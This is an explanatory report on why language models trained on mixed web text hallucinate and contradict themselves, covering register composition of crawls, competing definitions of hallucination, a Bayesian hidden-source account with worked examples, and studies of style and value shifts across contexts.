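# Hallucination and incoherence in language models trained on pooled internet text

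## What is pooled web text, and what counts as hallucination or incoherence?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, which developers train on huge amounts of writing, much of it copied from the web. Some of a chatbot's answers are false although nothing in the wording warns the reader, which is usually called hallucination. Others contradict themselves, or change manner or viewpoint for no apparent reason, which is more loosely called incoherence. One suspected cause of both is pooled web text, meaning training text that mixes encyclopedias, shops, forums, sermons and fiction, usually without labels identifying who wrote what. The communities behind these texts differ in style and in what they take to be true.

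### From web pages to a stream of tokens

The first stage of training is pretraining, and its raw material is a crawl, an automated copy of a large part of the web. Commercial developers mostly keep their recipes private, but academic groups publish theirs. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, document every step in the making of a public collection known as HPLT v2. They started from 4.5 petabytes of crawls by two web archives, the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Their software pulled the main text out of each page and discarded menus, tables and comment sections. It then identified the language and removed near-duplicates. The extracted text took up about one seventy-fifth of the space of the original crawls, and the finished collection holds some 8 trillion tokens in 193 languages.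 (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

The web address and crawl time survive this processing, but they are stored separately from the text, and an ordinary pretraining run uses only the text. The author's name is often missing by then. Extraction software is likely to have removed any byline or site banner outside the main text, along with the menus. The model can then learn about the source only from clues in the prose.

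For training, software joins the documents end to end, usually with a marker at each boundary, so that a recipe may follow directly on a blog post about divorce law. The model works through this stream. At every position it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the training program compares those probabilities with the token that in fact comes next. Over a stretch of T tokens the score, or loss, is

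$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it in view of the tokens before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69; one to which it gave one in a hundred costs 4.6. After each batch of text the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers a little so as to lower the loss, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens.

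The loss formula has no term for truth, so if the next sentence of a forum post is wrong, the model lowers its loss by giving that sentence a high probability.

### How mixed the stream is

The variation that matters here is in register, the linguists' term for a variety of language tied to a situation of use, such as news, instructions, advertising copy or forum discussion. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) counted the English tokens in each register of HPLT v2, after deduplication but before quality filtering, as a first step towards training a small model on each register.

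| Register | Typical texts | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinionated texts, religious sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Automatically translated pages | 306 |
| How-to | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
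| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

Advertising and opinion together make up more of the text than wikis and information sites do. There is roughly as much machine-translated text as forum discussion, and very little transcribed speech, even though people use language mostly by speaking.

These counts are rough, and adding them up to calculate percentages would be a mistake. A document can carry several register labels or none. In the English part of HPLT v2, Burchell and colleagues found that 23.6% of documents had several and 2.5% had none. One subtype of informational description, texts describing a thing or a person, even has more tokens (781 billion) than its parent category. The labels were assigned by an automatic classifier, whose F1 score (a combined measure of how many of its labels are right and how many of the right labels it finds) averaged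 77% on the five languages used to tune it. A better classifier would not remove the overlap. *Beyond the English Web* (2021), an earlier study of web registers, notes that some documents lack the clear marks of any single register. For example, a recipe page that opens with a family story and closes by selling a frying pan combines narrative, instructions and advertising.

The mix also depends on how engineers process the crawl. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes the 30-trillion-token successor to HPLT v2. Across languages, the most common subtypes in HPLT v2 were narrative blogs and encyclopedia articles. In the new version, news reports are the most common, and in the larger European languages product descriptions written to sell tend to match or overtake the narrative texts. The paper's likely explanation is that for most languages the new version removes duplicates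 across all crawls together, whereas HPLT v2 removed them within each crawl separately and so kept many copies of the same Wikipedia pages.

### Which language does a language model model?

*The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on English web text is a model of particular varieties of English, not of English as a whole. It defines a variety as a population of texts picked out by facts external to the texts, mainly who produced them, in what situation, and when. Varieties defined by the writers' social background are dialects, a term that here covers class and ethnicity as well as region. Varieties defined by situation are registers, and those defined by date are periods. The three are independent. For example, a lawyer from Glasgow and one from Atlanta can each write both a contract and an angry post about football.

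A community here means a group of people who write for one another and share conventions and background assumptions, such as the regulars of a parenting forum or the editors of an encyclopedia. Its writing usually has a recognisable dialect and register, and its members treat certain claims as settled.

The argument is that any collection of texts is a sample from some variety, if only the smallest one that contains them all. A model fitted to the collection is therefore a model of that variety, even if nobody has identified it or the sample represents it badly. So the variety behind a web-trained model is something like "whatever the crawler fetched and the filters kept", which is no one's native way of writing. On this view, many of language models' problems come from a mismatch between the variety developers had in mind and the one they sampled. For instance, a model trained only on American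 text would be likely to misread a British "boot" or "underground".

The thesis is so general that it can hardly be false, because every collection counts as a sample of something. It is a way of framing the problem, and the paper is a position paper that offers no new experiment to support it. The claim about mismatch is more specific and could be wrong in particular cases. Dialect and register, as linguists study them, are mostly matters of vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation rather than belief. Grieve and colleagues expect that training on a wider range of dialects would bring in a wider range of viewpoints. This is plausible, but it has to be shown that a model's factual claims vary with its style.

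### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. It continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists. Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on example dialogues and on judgements of which replies are better. ChatGPT began as a GPT-3.5 base model adapted for dialogue in this way. Grieve and colleagues remark that the dialogue it models is much less diverse and more artificial than ordinary English conversation.

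Post-training gives the model a default register, the even, helpful tone familiar to chatbot users, which makes the mixture of sources in its training text harder to see. When a base model drifts from encyclopedia to forum, its style visibly changes. An assistant may keep the same courteous tone while the content of its answers varies, so a result obtained on one kind of model may not apply to the other.

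### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has changed its meaning at least once, and the older sense is still in use. Machine translation researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarisation then used it for statements that the source document does not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defined it as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition that much later work adopted, and distinguished two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 but the article dates it to 2019. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source, and it may well be true.

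That definition needs a source document, and people who ask a chatbot a question generally don't supply one. As chatbots spread, "hallucination" came to cover any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, show how the two senses can conflict. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and someone asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarising could call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on question answering could call it correct. They propose defining, for every test, a reference world (the body of facts that counts as true) and a rule for what prevails when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one claim in it is false by that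 standard. The proposal is especially apt for pooled web text because the pool contains many reference worlds, including Holmes fan forums, where the Baker Street address is correct.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. In 40% of them the word meant any factual error, in 35% a confident or plausible error, in 21% unfaithfulness to a given document, and in 4% inconsistency within a single response. Of the 24 first authors of hallucination papers they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work. People who label examples also disagree. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a public competition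 in detecting hallucinations, concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree and that different speakers set the threshold differently.

In this report, a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or unsupported. "Confidently" means only that the text expresses no explicit doubt, as in Kim and colleagues' definition. They define it this way because an error stated without a warning such as "I'm not sure" doesn't prompt the reader to check it. The definition covers both false claims that the model repeats from its training text and details that appear nowhere in that text, although these two kinds of error have different causes.

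Shao (2025) reports in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, cited as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. The search system had supplied the page, so pretraining need not be to blame. Register still mattered, because the story was harmless to readers who knew what kind of text it was, but became a falsehood when the software restated it as reference material.

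### What counts as incoherence

"Incoherence" is even less settled, because researchers have given it conflicting technical definitions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, meaning differences in its answers between runs. A model that returns the same wrong answer every time scores zero. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability estimates fit together as the laws of probability require, and asks some of the questions in three wordings. It classes violations that appear only under some wordings as instability and those that persist under every wording as incoherence. An error that never varies can therefore count as incoherence in *Latent Coherence* but not in *The Hot Mess of AI*. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) computes another incoherence score from true and false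 examples that each model generated for 32 concepts.

In this report, incoherence means a contradiction or an unmotivated change of speaker, register or belief. A text's beliefs are the factual assumptions it expresses, and a change that the user asked for does not count as unmotivated. An attentive reader can catch incoherence within a single output. Incoherence can also occur between outputs, when equivalent prompts produce conflicting answers, and someone who asks only once cannot notice it.

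Incoherence and hallucination overlap. When a model contradicts itself on a matter of fact, at least one of its claims is false, but a model can also be consistently wrong. To test for this overlap, Kim and colleagues asked each question in 30 paraphrases and also varied the instructions and the settings that control randomness. If any variant drew the right answer, they classed the original error as a "semantic illusion", which is both a hallucination and a case of incoherence between outputs. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they classed it as a "confabulation". The labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

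An invented example separates the faults. Suppose a model is writing an encyclopedia entry and has produced the true sentence "Goldfish can retain learned associations for months." It might continue in any of these ways:

- "mine goes mental when he hears the food tub lol". The register has changed and the speaker with it, but nothing false has appeared. This is incoherence without hallucination.
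- "The species is native to the rivers of southern France." The tone is exactly right and the claim is wrong, since goldfish come from East Asia. This is hallucination without any change of register.
- "everyone knows they forget everything after three seconds so a tiny bowl is fine". Here the register shifts, the claim is false, and it contradicts the sentence before it.

Now suppose that each answer is consistent in itself, but a model answers "months" to "How long do goldfish retain what they learn?" and "three seconds" to "do goldfish rly forget everything lol". Someone who wants the fact could use either prompt, but they aren't equivalent for a program that predicts how a web page continues, because the two phrasings appear on different sorts of page, where different answers tend to follow.

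## Why can one model write like many communities, and switch between them?

The wording of "do goldfish rly forget everything lol" suggests a forum rather than an encyclopedia, and a program can better predict how the page continues by using such clues. The hidden-source account of language models makes this idea precise and explains fairly well why a small change in the prompt can change both the style and the facts of the answer. It explains much less well why a single answer contradicts itself.

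### A sum over hidden sources

Suppose that every text in the pool has one source (the author, site or community that shaped its style and claims) and that the model never sees which. A perfect predictor of such a pool would compute

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}, s)$$

where s runs over all the sources. The last factor is the probability that source s would write that token next. The factor before it is the probability that the text so far came from s, which follows from Bayes' rule: take the share of the pool that s wrote, multiply it by the probability that s would produce this text, and rescale so that the results for all sources add up to one.

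*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this kind to explain how a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The hidden variable is a "concept" that governs a whole document, such as the format of an encyclopedia biography, which tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022), the hidden variable is a writer with beliefs, desires and intentions.

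The phrase "first floor" shows how the formula works. Most Americans use it for the floor at street level, and the British use it for the floor above. If 70% of the writers in a training pool are American and 30% are British, the model should give the street-level meaning a probability of 0.7 when a prompt contains no regional clue. This split is invented but plausible. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted matched pairs of American and British words in C4, a public collection of web pages, and found that 67% of the occurrences were American.

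Now let the prompt mention a lift. Say that the word has probability 0.02 at that point in a British text and 0.001 in an American one, where "elevator" is usual. Then

$$P(\text{British} \mid \text{“lift”}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.02}{0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.7 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.0060}{0.0067} \approx 0.90$$

One ordinary word, "lift", has raised the British share from 30% to about 90%, so "first floor" now more likely means the floor above ground level. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the share to 99.4%. The person who typed "lift" may not have known that the word would affect the answer.

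Training pushes a model towards this calculation even though no document carries a label. Some texts in the toy pool mention a lift and then state where the first floor is. A model that ignored the clue and kept to 70/30 would incur an average loss of 1.12 on the word that gives the floor's location, compared with 0.33 for a model that made the update.

### Do trained networks infer the source?

The formula describes a perfect predictor, which real networks are not. Andreas tested the idea by training a small network on articles from an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and no byline. The network was trained on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions. Of the articles it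 then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything. The articles contradicted one another, as the training articles did, but each one fitted some type of author.

The network's internal state also carried information about the author. A simple classifier used the state at the fifth token to identify the author type of unseen articles with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The classifier alone could have found information that the network never used, but the second result shows that changing the state changed the output.

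Product reviews are a natural case with much the same structure, because reviewers disagree with one another but each review is usually consistent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

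Xie and colleagues studied the question theoretically. Their example prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". Few web pages look like this. They proved that a perfect predictor would still identify the right concept as the examples accumulate, provided the rival concepts differ from it enough to outweigh the confusion caused by the odd format. Networks they trained on a small artificial dataset did learn from examples in the prompt, and this depended on the training documents having hidden concepts. Larger networks also learned better from the prompt than smaller ones with the same training loss, which the theory doesn't cover, so the loss alone is not enough to tell how well a network infers the source.

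*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on a model in real use. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open assistant model, prompts with up to 128 questions already answered as a persona would answer them, such as someone who thinks life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the next answer would fit the persona. It rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Bayes' rule gives a curve of this shape, because each example adds to the logarithm of the odds. A Bayesian model fitted to part of the data predicted the rest with a correlation of 0.98. But in the fitted model each further example counts for less than the one before, whereas Bayes' rule gives equal weight to equally informative, independent examples.

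Two papers from 2026 follow this process within a prompt. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) compares the probability a model assigns to text written in character under a prompt that sets up the character and under one that doesn't. Without the character prompt, the model at first assigns the text a very low probability, which rises over several dozen tokens towards its level under the character prompt. Gradual inference of the source would produce this pattern, but adaptation to recent vocabulary could produce a similar one, and the paper calls its Bayesian interpretation speculative. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) treats a model's internal state as a blend of directions that represent personas. After enough statements from one persona, the coefficient on that persona averaged 0.96. For a pretrained model, however, nobody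 can compute the correct probability for comparison.

This evidence makes it likely that models do something similar to the sum over sources for traits that leave many traces in the text, though it does not prove that they carry out the sum itself. Researchers have since asked whether a writer's truthfulness is one of those traits.

### An exact mixture keeps to one source

It is tempting to conclude that a model trained on a pool of voices will jump between them in mid-sentence. The formula implies the opposite. Multiplying its predictions together over a whole text of T tokens gives

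$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{s} P(s) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, s)$$

The right-hand side describes picking a source once, with probability P(s), and letting that source write everything. Sampling token by token from an exact mixture therefore produces the same texts, with the same probabilities, as choosing one source at the start and keeping it throughout. This works because the model's own output becomes part of "the text so far". Once the model has written that the first floor is at street level, that sentence is evidence of an American source, and the later predictions reflect it.

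In the example without a clue, two separate runs will disagree about the first floor 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3, twice over), and with the lift in the prompt they still disagree 19% of the time. Each run is internally consistent. If a model instead drew a new source before each of five statements about floors, only 17% of its runs (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) would stick to one convention. Pooling explains why two people can get different answers from the same chatbot, but it doesn't by itself explain why a chatbot would change its convention between paragraphs.

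The one exception is when some sources mix conventions themselves, like the authors in Andreas's encyclopedia who believe everything. An exact mixture will reproduce their texts too, in proportion to their share of the training data.

All of this assumes that the software samples tokens at their stated probabilities, but it can instead take the most likely token every time. Then every run whose prompt gives no clue puts the first floor at street level, and the usage of the other 30% of writers never appears. Nayeem and Rafiei found something like this: the models they tested wrote mostly American English when a prompt did not specify a variety. Settings between these two extremes are common. One squares the probabilities and rescales them, which would turn 70/30 into roughly 84/16.

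Coherence can also compound a sampling error. Andreas gives the example of a model that has generated "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then samples the unlikely word "sentient". To continue plausibly, the model now has to predict what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would write. A model that infers the source more accurately will therefore produce text that supports the mistake more consistently.

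### Two early chatbots

Researchers noticed the problem of inconsistent speakers well before they had this explanation for it. Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a network on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It said it was a lawyer when asked "what is your job?" but a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Their basic method fed the network's predicted word back in at each step, without random sampling, so chance probably didn't cause the inconsistency.

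The training data explains this better. The subtitles did not mark who was speaking, and Vinyals and Le assumed that a new character spoke each line, which was often untrue. The network learned to predict each line from only the line before it, so training did not reward consistency with earlier answers. A line of film dialogue also contains few clues about which of thousands of characters is speaking.

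Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, saw the same failure in a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. It gave its home as Los Angeles, Madrid or England, depending on the wording of the question. They described the likeliest reply as in effect a "consensus response" of everybody in the training data. Such a consensus need not describe any possible person, because the likeliest answers to where someone lives and where someone grew up may come from different groups of people. Always taking the likeliest answer therefore makes repeated runs of one question agree, but the answers to different questions can still contradict each other.

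Their remedy was to give the network the speaker's identity as an input. They assigned each of about 74,000 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers adjusted in training along with the rest of the network. The network received the replying user's vector at every word of the reply. It grouped users by traits such as age and country without any labels for those traits. It could therefore give a British answer when replying as a user who sounded British, even to a question that user had never answered. In the formula, the vector takes the place of inferring the source.

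Adding speaker vectors helped modestly. Perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, fell from 47.2 to 42.2. Human judges then compared the two systems on pairs of questions that should have matching answers, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Excluding ties, they found the system with speaker vectors at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. Clear verdicts were rare, at 6.1% for the new system and 1.6% for the old one. One simulated user came from Indonesia and lived in Jakarta, but answered "England" when asked where they were from, and had studied both business and psychology. Li and colleagues regarded their system as a compromise between a model of one person and a model of conversation in general, and these results suggest it often behaved more like the latter. Later attempts to label pretraining documents with their source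 apply the same idea on a far larger scale.

### Why one text can still contradict itself

An exact mixture explains incoherence within one text only where the sources are incoherent. The rest must come from how real models and training text depart from the formula.

Imperfect inference of the source has the best evidence. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) in effect tested a real version of the "first floor" example. They put a word with a British spelling, such as "flavour", into a neutral sentence and measured whether two models, T5 and GPT-2, then preferred "harbour" or "harbor". The second word came either immediately after the first or after ten neutral words. They made the same comparison in each model's web training text, or in an open copy of it. The table gives the share of British spellings after a British first word.

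| | Adjacent words | Words further apart |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 61% | 52% |
| Its training text | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-2 | 64% | 51% |
| Open copy of its training text | 66% | 72% |

At close range the models match the text closely. Further on they drift towards American spelling, while the human writers become more consistent. The clue does not vanish altogether: ten words after an American spelling, T5 gives the British form only 17%, against 52% after a British one. But in the training text the corresponding figures are 7% and 73%, so the model has kept only about half of the contrast. (The comparison is rough, because the distant pairs in the training text can be any distance apart.)

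Nielsen and colleagues then trained T5 further on text in which every sentence followed one convention. The decline with distance disappeared, so this kind of network can evidently carry the clue across ten words. But overall consistency fell, mainly because the model kept to American spelling less often. Both models are old, and this version of T5 has only 770 million parameters, so the effect in current models may be much smaller.

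Weak clues, a common explanation for inconsistent text, can't cause it alone. A model that reproduced the mixture of communities exactly would write consistent text even with no clue to start from, because its own first choice would become the clue for what follows. Weak clues lead to inconsistency when the model also underuses them. A model may underuse even strong clues. When Nayeem and Rafiei explicitly asked for British English, the models shifted towards it but sometimes still favoured American forms. That result describes the overall balance of a model's output and doesn't show whether individual answers mixed the two.

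The case that long outputs will mix conventions rests on arithmetic. Suppose that a model describing floors keeps to its source most of the time, but before one statement in ten, on average, it loses track and draws again from the original 70/30 split. Then 16% of its five-statement texts will mix the two conventions, and 83% of its fifty-statement texts will. That 83% is the same share as if the model drew again before every statement in a five-statement text. A fault too rare to notice in a paragraph could thus spoil most long reports, if real models have such a fault and nothing corrects it. The spelling experiment tested a separation of only ten words, which is very little to extrapolate from. In 2022 Andreas also blamed context windows of a few thousand tokens, which are too short to hold a writer's whole set of beliefs. Windows have grown a great deal since then, so this explanation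 is weaker for articles of ordinary length.

Some training documents mix speakers, and a model may be incoherent because it has learned them accurately. Nielsen and colleagues examined pairs of spelling variants that appeared in the same passage. In C4, 10.8% of these pairs combined a British form with an American one, and in Wikipedia 15.4% did. One version of Wikipedia's article on air locks contained both "vapor" and "vapour" because editors had added the two words years apart. Documents also commonly mix registers, as the overlapping register labels in HPLT v2 showed. T5 closely matched its training text for adjacent words, which suggests that models copy the rate of mixing in their training text. They may copy mixed opinions and mixed facts in the same way, but that is a guess.

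The last possible cause is the practice of packing documents end to end for training. An ideal predictor would start afresh at the marker between two documents, ignoring a recipe when predicting the blog post about divorce law that follows it. Real networks do this imperfectly. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) compares several ways of arranging documents and reports that packing related ones together reduces distraction from earlier text and improves results on a wide range of later tasks. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that blocking the network's view of other documents lowers the loss on ordinary text, but that seeing them helps when the documents are related. These experiments show that unrelated neighbours hamper learning, but they measured loss and task scores, not whether the finished model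 changes speaker halfway through an answer. A model trained on packed text might learn to treat a faint break, such as a blank line, as the start of somebody else's document, but this is conjecture.

Some contradictions seem to have nothing to do with sources. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 an opening in which the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died. The model, choosing the most likely token at each step, wrote that her mother had always made it for her when she was a child. The speaker and register stay the same, but the model fails to account for what "before" implies. A model trained only on one careful author's work could presumably make the same mistake.

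### A cast of characters, and an objection

The popular idea that a chatbot plays roles is related to the hidden-source account. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, start from a base model whose prompt describes a helpful assistant and includes some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is whatever such a character would reply, so the model in effect plays the part. They add that, unlike an actor who knows the part in advance, the model has only a range of characters compatible with the conversation so far, and each exchange narrows the range. They call this range a superposition of simulacra, or simulated characters. It corresponds to P(s | text so far) in the formula.

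Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot need not choose an object, as long as each answer fits the earlier ones. When the player gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a classroom exercise and likens it to a version described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the players agree on no object beforehand and arrive at one through the questions. Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could easily record its choice in notes hidden from the user, so the example does not apply to an assistant that does this.

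On this reading, if a chatbot puts the first floor at street level in one conversation and a storey higher in the next, there may be no fact about which answer it "really" believes. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no authentic voice behind the characters it plays, and Andreas sees no reason to expect a model as a whole to hold beliefs when the people who wrote its training text disagreed.

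But the role-play vocabulary fits almost any output. Shanahan and colleagues discuss a model that was trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and names France as the champions. They describe it as playing a knowledgeable person in 2018. That description is fair, but out-of-date training text explains the error just as well without any characters. The formula has a similar weakness, because any collection of texts counts as a mixture of sources if each document can be its own source. The formula is informative only if a source has habits that carry over to cases the model has never seen, as a real author's do.

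Nielsen and colleagues tested for that with made-up words. A British writer who had to choose between "glavour" and "glavor" would very probably pick the first. After a real British spelling, T5 gave invented British forms only 44%, compared with 61% for real words. The context had some effect, since the figure for invented British forms fell to 32% after an American spelling. But the model seems to have learned mainly which existing words appear together, and only weakly that some people write "-our". The test used ten invented forms and one small model, and a larger model might well do better.

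So it seems safer to think of a source in the formula as a bundle of habits than as a person. With real British and American spellings, the habits go together fairly well over short stretches of text, but with invented spellings they barely do. The "first floor" example relies on the unstated assumption that a word like "lift" and a belief about how floors are numbered belong to the same bundle, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee.

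## Do models in fact shift style, values and facts across communities and cultures?

If models do learn a word like "lift" and a belief about floors as one bundle, a prompt that sounds like one community should bring out that community's style, opinions and factual assumptions, even if the user doesn't want them. But post-training gives a model a default register, and decoding that favours the most likely tokens suppresses minority usage, so a chatbot might instead give everyone the same style, values and facts. Either would be a fault, since a Korean user, for example, is badly served both by answers that change with the phrasing and by answers written for Americans.

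The evidence suggests different answers for style, values and facts. Assistants adapt their style too little. The values they state vary a lot, but often for reasons unrelated to any community. Their factual answers depend heavily on the language of the question, and some of that variation is correct.

### Style

In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up the style of richer and poorer writers. They collected 3,677 Reddit posts and 1,094 YouTube video captions. They looked for poorer writers in forums and videos about poverty, frugality and benefits, and for richer ones in those about hobbies that sociologists associate with wealth, such as golf and sailing.

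They gave the first 25 words of each text to four assistants (GPT-5 and open models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families), asked them to complete it, and compared each completion with what the person had written. The comparison used 94 measures, including average word length, the rate of pronouns and the share of words that occur only once.

One prompt asked only for a completion. A second also asked the model to keep the style, tone and diction of the opening, but this made little difference. The models followed the writers in a few respects, such as using more pronouns and adverbs for the poorer group, but on most measures they adapted slightly or not at all. Their vocabulary was always more repetitive than the human writers', and Gemma and GPT-5 wrote about twice as much as the humans did.

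A third prompt stated whether the writer had a lower or upper socioeconomic status. This made the models distinguish the groups more sharply, but they often overdid it. Richer writers used slightly longer words than poorer ones, and all four models exaggerated the difference in both directions. Some changes went the wrong way. Richer writers' posts were shorter, but Mistral and Qwen wrote longer ones for them. Bassignana and colleagues say the result was often closer to caricature than to emulation.

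The failure seems less dramatic given how similarly the two groups write. A standard readability formula puts their Reddit posts at US school grades 7.04 and 7.18, and only 31 of the measures differed reliably between the groups on Reddit. A model could ignore social class and still come close to both groups on many measures. The groups are also approximate, since people who post about sailing aren't necessarily rich, and the difference in topic may itself affect style. The claim that models match upper-class style better has the weakest support, a test of Gemma alone in which the output came closer to the richer group's style when the opening was 80 words long.

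Larger differences, such as those between news and forum writing, seem to survive better. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) had assistants continue Wikipedia articles and news reports from their openings, and write answers for "Explain Like I'm 5", a forum for simple explanations, from thread titles. Llama-3.3-70B's sentences averaged 27.7 words in the news reports and 20.4 on the forum, compared with 24.6 and 18.6 for the human writers, so the gap between the two registers was slightly wider in the model's writing.

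Within each register, however, the models' writing was more uniform than people's. Ju and colleagues compared the texts on reading difficulty and four aspects of sentence structure in each of the three registers. In fourteen of the fifteen comparisons, the Llama models' output varied less than the human originals. In most comparisons, unusually complex writing was also rarer in the models' output, though it did not disappear. The researchers sampled at a setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the reduced variation doesn't come from sampling that favors the most likely tokens.

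Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, reports much larger distortions. He counted 24 features in 1,000 outputs from each of 17 models, 13 of them in the main comparison, and compared each feature's rate with its rate in a sample of 100,000 human documents. Averaged over the 13 models, headings were about 169 times as common as in the human text, "in conclusion" 50 times and bullet points 31 times. Semicolons appeared at 3% of their human rate and em dashes at 18%. On average, 20 of the 24 features differed from their human rate by more than 10%.

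These ratios compare a model's answers with the whole mixture of human documents. But on the hidden-source account, a request to explain something should make the model draw on explanatory sources, which use more headings and lists than forums do. Mahapatra calls this context shift and considers it the main cause. He adds a second mechanism, in which some features make the following text so predictable that the style sustains itself. For example, a model that has written "1." is very likely to write "2." later. The counts fit this explanation but don't separate the two mechanisms. A model with a ratio of 169 for headings may still be able to write without them when the prompt looks like a diary.

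As a remedy, Mahapatra proposes rewarding a model during training for being less certain about the next word. He trained four small models from scratch with different strengths of this reward. The average ratio, where 1 means that the features occur at their human rates, was 0.63 without the reward and 0.96 with the weakest reward. He nevertheless recommends the strongest reward, which gave a ratio of 0.78 and the most varied vocabulary. It also raised perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, from 48 to 787. A model that predicts text this badly would be of little use, and some of its variety is probably noise.

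### Values

Researchers usually measure a model's values with questionnaires written for people. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) used a typical procedure in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They put each question in a separate prompt, without the model's earlier answers. The prompt listed the answer options by letter and ended with "Answer:", and they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. They ran each questionnaire 50 times with the options in different orders, because the order can affect the choice, and combined the answers into scores. One questionnaire covers ten personal values, such as security and achievement. Another covers six dimensions on which national cultures differ, such as individualism and tolerance of uncertainty.

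They then put questions to a 2023 version of ChatGPT in contexts that ought to make no difference to its answers. Some questions followed a short conversation about chess, grammar, poetry, history or a joke. Some appeared inside a Python program, a C++ program or a configuration file. Others came after a Wikipedia paragraph about a kind of music, such as jazz or gospel. The topic of conversation and the format each significantly shifted the scores for all ten personal values and all six cultural dimensions. The music paragraphs shifted nine values and four dimensions. For example, the model's answers scored higher on indulgence after the conversation about a joke than after the one about grammar, and lower on benevolence in C++ than in an ordinary chat.

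Kovač and colleagues conclude that a model has no single set of values. They describe it as a superposition of perspectives, with each context bringing out one of them. This resembles the role-play view, but a perspective need not belong to a character. It can be that of a log file or of a program with thousands of authors. They attribute the effect to the many communities behind the training text but don't test that explanation. For most of the shifts, it is hard to say which community would be responsible, such as which one would explain the benevolence a model expresses in the context of C++ code.

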